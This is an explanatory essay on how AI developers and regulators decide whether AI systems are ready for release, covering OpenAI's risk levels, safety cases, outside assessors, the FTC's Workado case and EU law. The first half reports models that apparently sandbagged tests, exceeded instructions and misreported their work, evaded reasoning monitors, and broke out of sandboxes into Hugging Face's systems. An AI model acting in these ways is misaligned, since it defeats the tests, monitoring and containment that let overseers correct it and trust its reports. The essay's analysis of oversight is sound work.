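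It is also easier to show that a model has a capability than to show that it lacks one. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the upcoming GPT-6 Astra was at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* describes this level as the ability to find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems, or to plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. Without waiting for a final assessment, OpenAI paused all work on the model except work that met stricter security requirements. This was sensible, because a model that fails to find a vulnerability in a test may succeed with better tools or more time.

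The definitions of the levels are public, but experts still have to judge whether test results meet them, and different tests can give conflicting results. As thezvi reads them, OpenAI's own results suggested that GPT-6.2 Astra had made very little progress in biology since GPT-6 Astra, but Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. Thezvi favours one possible explanation, that the model recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed. If so, the ratings could be too low.

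### Limiting who can use a model, and for what

In early September, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, but still released it with restrictions. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme got the model first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow within days. OpenAI reserved the strongest cybersecurity capabilities for a small group of trusted testers.

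According to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*, the general version would review code for security problems and fix them, but it refused more advanced requests, such as writing a program to show that a vulnerability can be exploited. The same model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of the ability to exploit vulnerabilities, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6. So the released model still had the dangerous skill, and the public's protection depended on the refusals. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* says the model was significantly harder than its predecessor to trick into harmful answers.

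Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose time horizons METR measured, more tightly. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* notes that Anthropic declined to release the model publicly and offered access only to approved organisations. Only a few organisations received it, whereas OpenAI gave many people a version of its own model that refuses certain requests.

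Approving each customer protects better against anonymous attackers, who can't look for ways around a model's refusals without access to it. It also excludes small companies and volunteer programmers who might have used the model to fix their own software. Either approach can give defenders a head start, but only until a model with similar skills becomes freely available.

OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra higher ratings: Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and High in AI self-improvement, a level that none of OpenAI's earlier public models had reached. At launch, OpenAI planned to give versions with fewer cybersecurity refusals only to a smaller, separately approved group.

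Restricting access does much less to address the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra. An approved organisation has no wish to attack anyone, but its agent could still exceed its instructions and misreport what it did. OpenAI could have offered the model to volunteers who checked all its work, much as Amazon did with its unfinished Alexa, but they would have needed to check the agent's actions because they couldn't rely on its reports.

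### Internal use comes first

A new model can already cause damage when employees start using it, before customers do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, summarises what a model can reach once employees start using it.

| Stage | Who uses the model | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
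| Research | Researchers who train and test it | An isolated environment, with no live internet access during frontier training |
| Internal deployment | Employees doing practical work | The wider internet, Slack messages, code and internal systems |
| External deployment | Customers and other organisations | The files, accounts and services they connect it to |

OpenAI evaluates the model and its safeguards at each stage, and a model must pass a safety review to reach the next stage. The company says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, which leaves it unclear when the group must review them. A committee of OpenAI's board oversees the decisions. OpenAI had already required GPT-6 Astra to pass a blocking alignment evaluation before employees could use it.

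Treating internal use as a form of release is better than checking a model only once, before launch. A model that writes code for the company can affect the company's systems, including those used to build later models. An employee's agent can also send a confidential file to the wrong place as easily as a customer's can.

GPT-6.1 Astra failed the review for external release, and ITPro reports that OpenAI didn't say whether it would keep testing the model internally. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* says the company planned to investigate the cause of the regression and refine the underlying model. That work probably requires running the model, so withholding a model from the public does not remove all of the risk.

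In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment, gained internet access and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not released these models, so no decision about a public launch could have prevented the breach.

In September, a different unreleased OpenAI model got past network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours after its monitoring system raised the alarm, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

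Both incidents happened during research, so even a review before internal use would have come too late. OpenAI requires safeguards for High capability before deployment, which would also be too late. To prevent similar incidents, a company has to decide whether it is safe to train and test a model, before it knows exactly what the model will be able to do.

### Safety cases for frontier models

On the day OpenAI confirmed the GPT-6.1 Astra decision, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers justify continued training with safety cases, like the one Waymo maintains for its taxis. In a safety case, the developer has to explain why the model's test results, together with the safeguards, make the risk acceptable, rather than only report how the model performed.

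The claims that the research organisation Apollo Research is assessing at OpenAI show how such an argument works. They concern subversion, which means working covertly against the developers' intentions. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists four:

- Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
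- The models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Staff could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

A clean record during internal use is good evidence only if staff would have noticed an attempt, so a weakness in the last claim also weakens the one before it. OpenAI reports that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading checks on its written reasoning, so a clean record is less reassuring than it was for the older model. A reader could easily miss this by looking at the four sets of results separately.

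The second claim has a similar weak point because it assumes that the model can't tell a test from real work. If it can, its behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. A good safety case would state this assumption and give evidence for it.

A safety case can still be wrong. The company that writes it also wants to continue, and may look harder for supporting evidence than for objections. OpenAI acknowledges that it will be difficult to make AI safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complications. Engineers who assess a new aircraft can draw on decades of experience with similar parts, but experience with one AI model may be much less useful for assessing the next.

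In September, OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework for them. Its first guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for its results. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that they did not apply to internal or external deployment. By November, the company said it had introduced safety cases and was asking for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, which slowed its releases.

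OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It does not appear to have published the new version by early December, and it still used the High and Critical levels for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, is a separate document that applies parts of the existing policy to legal requirements in California and the European Union.

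A company may have good reason to revise thresholds it wrote before its models could reach them. But outsiders will need to compare the old and new versions closely, because revising thresholds when a model crosses one could also make the next release easier.

### Who checks the company's judgement?

OpenAI itself wrote the criteria for GPT-6.1 Astra, ran the tests and decided not to release the model. The decision counts in OpenAI's favour, because the company gave up a launch while competing fiercely with Anthropic for business customers. But the sacrifice was limited, since GPT-6 Astra was still available and a replacement arrived within two months. One strict decision also doesn't show how often OpenAI has been lenient, because outsiders can't tell a model that narrowly passes from one that passes easily.

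Barez argued that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging that it puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations whose staff will work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

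These assessors can see much more than earlier outside testers could, including unreleased models, training data and source code. Apollo is sending six people for four months. If a similar team had been in place in September, it might have reported how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short and whether OpenAI's tests were good enough to measure the shortfall.

The access still falls short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September, according to researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to inform OpenAI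 before any substantive conversation.

Documents may not record the doubts behind a decision. An assessor who saw only the formal results for the 2025 ChatGPT update, for instance, could have missed employees' discussion of sycophancy on Slack.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

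OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from what it publishes, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so. These terms help protect against a company hiding bad news, but only if the assessors learn of it.

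The assessors' reports may put pressure on OpenAI, but its leadership still decides what to release. The first assessments also focus on training and internal use, not on approving particular products. Oversight would be stronger if an independent body saw the pass marks before the tests and reported whether each released model met them. That body would need the expertise to understand the tests and enough independence to report findings the company didn't want.

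### When a competitor goes ahead

Competition makes voluntary criteria harder to keep. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

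The argument for this clause is that a company achieves little by withholding something attackers can already get elsewhere. If a rival's model will write a working attack on request, OpenAI's refusal may only send customers to the rival. But a second model with the same ability can still add risk. It may be cheaper or better at some attacks, and it gives attackers another set of safeguards to probe. Companies also have limited information about each other's safeguards, so one might relax its own because it underestimated a competitor's.

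Anthropic's policy shows how competition can weaken a commitment. In February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. The change has a rationale, since a company that pauses alone may lose its place to a less careful one. But it also makes the commitment weakest when competition is closest, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

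Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI seem to doubt that the present checks are enough. In November 2026, Axios cited more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with discussions at the two companies. According to Daily Sabah's summary of the Axios report, many employees questioned whether unreleased models had become too powerful for the public. Some wanted to keep future models for internal use only, others wanted training to stop, and others thought the problems could be fixed. Some feared that executives would put profits first.

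Unnamed sources may speak more freely than people who have to defend their employer, but readers can't tell how representative they are, and people with doubts have more reason to talk to a reporter. The account is evidence of disagreement inside the companies, but it can't establish how many employees share these concerns or whether the models are as dangerous as the sources fear.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that a model can be unsafe even if it never leaves the company, and that Anthropic may delay or withhold releases despite the cost. OpenAI's spokesperson said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. The Hugging Face breach showed that Anthropic's first point is right, which weakens the case of the employees who want to keep future models for internal use only. A company that did so would still need criteria for what those models may do, and customers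 could not notice when the criteria failed because they would not be using the models.

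## What the law requires of an AI system offered for sale

OpenAI wrote the criteria that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, and could have relaxed them, but a company that offers an AI system for sale must also follow rules it did not write. One of the simplest is that it needs evidence for its advertising claims. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices, enforced this rule against Workado, an Arizona company that had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate.

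Workado aimed the detector mainly at advertisers, marketers and students. People could check a limited amount of text for free, and from September 2023 to August 2024 they could pay $49 a month for unlimited checks. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado claimed the detector was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays, and recognised text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard.

The FTC alleged that Workado did not build or train the model behind the detector. Students in Norway had developed it for an undergraduate thesis on machine-written academic text and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it only on abstracts of research papers, half of them written by people and half by ChatGPT.

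The students tested the model on texts that were not in its training data and published the results. Workado took its figure of 98.3% from the tests on academic text. On other kinds of text, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. Workado did not run its own tests on marketing copy or on text from other AI programs.

The students' work met the research standard. Their model did well on the task they had chosen, and its worse results elsewhere were public. Workado then sold the model for use under different conditions without checking whether it worked in them.

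The model caught 53.2% of AI-written texts, which is different from classifying 53.2% of all texts correctly. The head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau was therefore too harsh in saying, when the case became public, that the product "did no better than a coin toss". If the students' test had equal numbers of AI-written and human texts, and both figures come from the same test, the results for 1,000 texts would be as follows.

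| | Flagged as AI | Passed as human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by AI | 266 | 234 | 500 |
| Written by people | 21 | 479 | 500 |

The detector wrongly flagged 21 of the human texts, while a coin flip would have flagged about 250. But users could not trust a pass, because a third of the texts that passed (234 of 713) were AI-written. A flag could also mislead them. If 100 out of 1,000 student essays were AI-written and the error rates stayed the same, the detector would flag about 53 of those 100, along with about 38 of the 900 essays that students wrote themselves.

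### The evidence behind a claim

Workado settled the case without admitting or denying the allegations. MLex's *US FTC gives final approval to consent order with Workado* (2025) reported on 28 August that the FTC had voted 3–0 to approve the final order. The order imposed no fine, but each later violation could cost Workado up to $53,088.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025) forbids Workado from making any claim about how well its AI detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. Qualified people must have gathered and assessed this evidence objectively, using methods that their profession generally accepts as accurate. The evidence must also be sufficient when considered with all other relevant and reliable evidence. Workado therefore can't cite a result of 98.3% on academic text and ignore a result of 74.5% on the kind of text its customers submit.

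The rule covers implied claims as well as explicit ones, and it applies each time Workado repeats a claim. An old test may no longer be enough to support a claim if the product or the AI programs whose output it has to detect have changed.

Workado must also keep the records an expert would need to judge its evidence, including:

- the test data and their sources
- the reasons for the choice of methods and measures
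- the steps it took to keep training data out of the test
- the reasons why the test data suit the expected uses of the product
- the statistical analysis, including counts of each kind of error.

It must also keep unfavourable tests and customer complaints. The duty to explain why the test data suit the expected uses addresses the central fault in this case, because a company that had to write down why research abstracts were a good test for marketing copy would probably have noticed the problem.

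The order doesn't set a minimum accuracy. Workado could sell a detector that is right 75% of the time if it advertised that figure and had evidence for it. The customers who sued Apple over Siri complained that advertised features were missing, whereas Workado delivered a working product but overstated its accuracy.

The order binds only Workado, and only for products that detect AI-generated content. Other companies are subject to the FTC Act's general ban on deceptive practices, which is less specific about tests. *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), a note to clients from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the standards of evidence for AI performance as still developing.

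Customers may also be unable to see the evidence. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes a duty to post a statement of the evidence online, but that duty appears in neither the proposed order itself nor the FTC's summary of the final order.

### Research and sale under the EU's AI Act

The FTC acted after Workado had advertised its product. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets requirements that certain systems must meet before sale. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act's text with this year's changes marked.

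The act doesn't apply to AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, even if the developer intends to sell the system later. Other law, such as data protection law, still applies to this work.

A system goes on the market when someone first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. The supply can be free of charge, and calling the system a beta makes no difference in itself. A system can also go into service without a sale, for example when a hospital builds its own alarm and starts using it on patients. The act allows for a system affecting people before any customer has it, much as OpenAI treats employees' use of a new model as a stage of release.

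The exemption for work before sale does not extend to testing in real-world conditions. A developer who tries out a high-risk system on real patients or job applicants has to meet conditions set out in Article 60 of the act:

- The developer submits a test plan to the authorities for approval.
- Participants normally give informed consent.
- Qualified people oversee the test.
- The developer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's outputs.
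- The test lasts no more than six months, with one possible extension of another six.

If the developer meets these conditions, the test doesn't count as placing the system on the market, so the developer can find out how the system performs in a real clinic before having to show that it is ready for sale.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the act in July, extended this option to medical devices and several other kinds of regulated product. It also lets member states permit such tests for products like cars, which have their own safety legislation. For those products, the amendment omits the condition that outputs be reversible, presumably because the effects of a collision can't be undone.

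Most of a seller's duties depend on the system's intended purpose, which the act defines as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The instructions, technical documents and sales materials all count as evidence of the intended purpose. A company that writes "for adults only" in the manual and "for the whole family" in the advertisement can't rely on the manual.

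The purpose also affects how strict the rules are. A detector that helps marketers make their writing less robotic would probably not be high-risk. The same detector might be high-risk if a company sold it to universities to catch cheating in exams, because the act lists monitoring students during tests as a high-risk use.

### Duties for high-risk systems

The AI Act treats two groups of systems as high-risk. The first is systems used for listed purposes that can seriously affect people's lives, such as hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The second is AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, including many medical devices.

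The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify the known and foreseeable risks from both the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, estimate how serious they are, reduce them, and use data from actual use to look for new ones. It must then judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall.

Before sale, the provider must define measures and thresholds that suit the system's intended purpose, then test the system against them. These thresholds are in effect acceptance criteria. Waymo's Safety Board likewise approves targets before each evaluation.

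The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life (Article 15), but it sets no general accuracy figure. A universal figure would be a poor rule. If 1% of patients have a disease, software that declares everyone healthy is 99% accurate and finds no cases. A tool that catches 95% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people is only about 90% accurate, but might be very useful for deciding who needs a second test.

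The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions, along with the metrics used to measure it and any known circumstances that could affect performance. Buyers can then compare the stated accuracy with their own results. The training and testing data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people and places the system is for. Of these duties, this one is most likely to reveal that a developer tested a tool in a different setting from the one it was sold for.

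To be robust, the system should withstand errors, faults and inconsistencies as far as possible, including those caused by the people and other systems around it. The act suggests backup systems as one way to achieve this. If a system continues to learn after sale, the provider must also reduce the risk that its own biased outputs become its future training data.

The amendment postponed all of these duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

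| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, education and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so a company that lawfully sells one copy of a hiring system in November 2027 can go on selling identical copies for years without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

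### When a faulty product injures someone

A product that meets every regulator's requirements can still injure someone. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, sets out when the injured person can claim compensation. It replaces a 1985 law and explicitly includes software. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that developers of AI systems count as manufacturers.

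The new directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* gives the date as 9 December, which was the original wording. Under that wording, a product first sold on 9 December would have fallen under neither law, because the old law covers only products from before that day. A correction published in May 2026 closed this gap.

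The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must pass by 9 December 2026 and report to the European Commission. If a country is late, an injured person there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a company, although national courts should interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible. A seller or claimant therefore has to check the law of the relevant country.

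The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of private data. It does not cover a product that merely performs badly. A business that lost money on wrong refunds, or a customer who paid for a poor text detector, would have to rely on contract or consumer law.

**What makes a product defective.** A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how the seller presents the product, how people will foreseeably use it, what its intended users need, and whether it can keep learning after sale. If a product is meant to prevent harm, courts also consider any failure to do so. This could matter for a sepsis alarm, whose failure injures nobody directly but may leave a patient untreated.

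A later improvement doesn't in itself make the earlier version defective. For example, Epic's second sepsis model is better than its first, but that alone would not prove that the first was defective.

A claimant normally has to prove that there was a defect and that it caused damage, although a court can presume the defect. Proof is hard to get if the evidence is in the company's test records, so a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence. The court must protect trade secrets, but can't refuse a request just because it involves them.

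The court must presume that the product is defective in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The claimant shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use.

A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. This could help someone harmed by a neural network whose decisions even its developers can't fully explain. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

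A company can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. The defence fails if another competent developer could have found the defect with an existing test, even if the company itself was unaware of it. Member states may keep existing laws that remove this defence, and may remove it for specific types of product if they can justify doing so in the public interest. The same defect could therefore lead to compensation in one country but not in another.

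**Updates after sale.** Under the directive, a company can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. It can't use this argument if the defect comes from an update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A company that can send out updates counts as still having control.

This rule suits AI products, which may change every few weeks. If an update made a driverless car pass stopped school buses, the company could not defend itself by showing that the original software was safe. Responsibility is less clear when a hospital trains a model on its own data. If the company that made the model authorises the training, as Epic did by recommending it, that company probably remains responsible. A hospital that substantially changes the model without permission and puts it into service could become liable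 as a manufacturer.

### One screening tool under three laws

Suppose a company develops software that screens chest X-rays for pneumonia. It tests the software on stored X-rays from 2,000 adults at one hospital. Of the 200 with pneumonia, the software finds 184, or 92%. The company advertises that the software finds 92% of cases in patients of all ages, and sells it to clinics in the US and the EU. The software finds only 60% of cases in children.

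Even for adults, the evidence is weaker than it appears. With 200 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 87% to 95%, and it applies only to patients and X-ray machines like those at that hospital.

**In the United States**, the FTC could object to the advertisement on the same grounds as in the Workado case, because the company tested the software under one set of conditions and made a claim about others. (Separately, the FDA would normally review software that analyses medical images before it is sold.) The company could test the software on children and at other hospitals, or narrow the claim to adults at the hospital where it did the test. If it narrowed the claim, it would have to do so in all of its advertising, including the pictures, because an accurate figure for adults beside a picture of a child could still imply that the software works for children.

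Under the AI Act, the original test on stored X-rays would probably fall under the exemption for work before sale, but the sale would not. The software would be high-risk because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, and the duties for high-risk systems would apply from August 2028. The company's advertising would make patients of all ages part of the intended purpose, and X-rays from adults at one hospital can't represent all those patients.

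The company could instead sell the software for adults only. It would still have to plan for foreseeable misuse, since a busy clinic might well use the software on a 15-year-old. A warning in the manual would help, but it would be safer if the software checked the patient's age and gave no result for minors.

If the company first sells the software in the EU before August 2028, it can keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting the AI Act's high-risk duties. The EU's medical device rules would still apply and require clinical evidence.

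Suppose the software misses pneumonia in a six-year-old and the delay causes lasting damage. Under the Product Liability Directive, the child's parents could point out that the company sold the software for all ages without testing it on children. They could ask the court to order the company to produce its test records, and if the company failed to do so, the court would presume a defect.

Causation would be harder to prove, because even good software misses some cases. Out of 100 children with pneumonia, this software misses 40. If it worked as well for children as for adults, it would miss 8. Assuming that those 8 are among the 40, the defect is responsible for 32 of the 40 misses, or 80%, but it may be impossible to tell which ones. Under the directive, the court must presume a causal link once the parents have established the defect and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically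 causes. The company could then try to show that any software would have missed the pneumonia on this X-ray.

The company could not plausibly claim that the defect was undiscoverable, because a test on children would have revealed it. A doctor's failure to notice the pneumonia wouldn't reduce the company's liability to the child, though the company might be able to recover some of the money from another company that shares liability under the directive.

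### Do the rules delay useful products?

Requirements for more evidence can keep a useful product from people who need it. Suppose doctors catch 80% of pneumonia cases in adults without the software and 92% with it. In a group of clinics with 100 adult cases a month, waiting a year for enough X-rays of children would mean 144 more missed cases in adults.

But the company can avoid most of this delay by selling the software for adults first. Under the EU's rules, the evidence required depends on the product's intended purpose, so a narrower claim needs less evidence. The delay is harder to avoid when a company can't divide its product so easily, as with a general-purpose assistant, or when it doesn't know what evidence the authorities will accept.

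The EU acknowledged in its 2026 amendment that compliance was more burdensome than expected because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. If no standard defines "appropriate" accuracy, a small company can spend a lot of money trying to show that its system has it. The amendment lets smaller companies use simpler documents, but they still need the same test data.

The exemption for older systems could also discourage improvements. A company that redesigns an old hiring system so that it makes fewer mistakes may have to meet all the new requirements, while a competitor that leaves its system unchanged does not.

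Postponing the rules also has risks. Hospitals used Epic's first sepsis model for about three years before independent researchers showed how many cases it missed. Other safety rules still cover medical devices in the EU in the meantime, but hiring software has no comparable approval system, so some applicants will face weakly tested software for another 16 months.

The Product Liability Directive and the FTC's advertising rules don't require approval before sale, so they delay products only by making companies more cautious. They can make a company too cautious, because it may have to compensate people its product harms but isn't rewarded for every injury the product prevents. The directive limits this problem by making companies liable only for harm caused by a defect. Software that misses 8% of cases, as disclosed in its instructions, isn't necessarily defective each time it misses one.

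### How much the seller decides

Critics can also argue that these laws leave too much to the seller. Under the AI Act, the provider defines the intended purpose, chooses the measures, sets the thresholds and judges whether the residual risk is acceptable. For most of the listed high-risk uses, it also assesses its own compliance. Outside assessment of those uses is largely limited to biometric systems, such as software that identifies people by their faces.

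The 2026 amendment gives providers some further influence by making a component's safety function depend on the purpose they give it. Software meant only for convenience or efficiency generally doesn't qualify. But a component still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people's health and safety, however the provider describes it.

Enforcement after the fact can also be slow. Workado advertised its detector's accuracy until June 2024, and the FTC announced its proposed order ten months later. EPIC, a US privacy group, urged the FTC to make Workado submit its accuracy claims to an independent auditor, but the FTC's summary of the final order includes no such requirement. An audit before the advertising began could have been cheap and effective, since the students' results were already public.

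There are good reasons to give sellers some discretion. They usually know the product best, and a fixed threshold that suits a cancer test may be useless for hiring software. Their choices also leave records that authorities or courts can examine. A company that sets a very low threshold may have to explain it to a judge, who is not bound by the company's opinion when deciding what safety the public is entitled to expect.

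The threat of liability is strongest for products that can injure people. Someone who loses a job opportunity because of inaccurate hiring software can't claim under the Product Liability Directive unless the software also caused damage the directive covers. Discrimination or data protection law might help, but the applicant may never learn that the software made a mistake.

More specific standards would answer part of both complaints. A standard for pneumonia software could require results from at least three hospitals, separate figures for children and adults, and a minimum share of cases caught. Companies would know what to test and have less freedom to choose an easy test. The AI Act already provides for technical standards, and a company that follows an approved one is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The EU postponed the rules because these standards were late.
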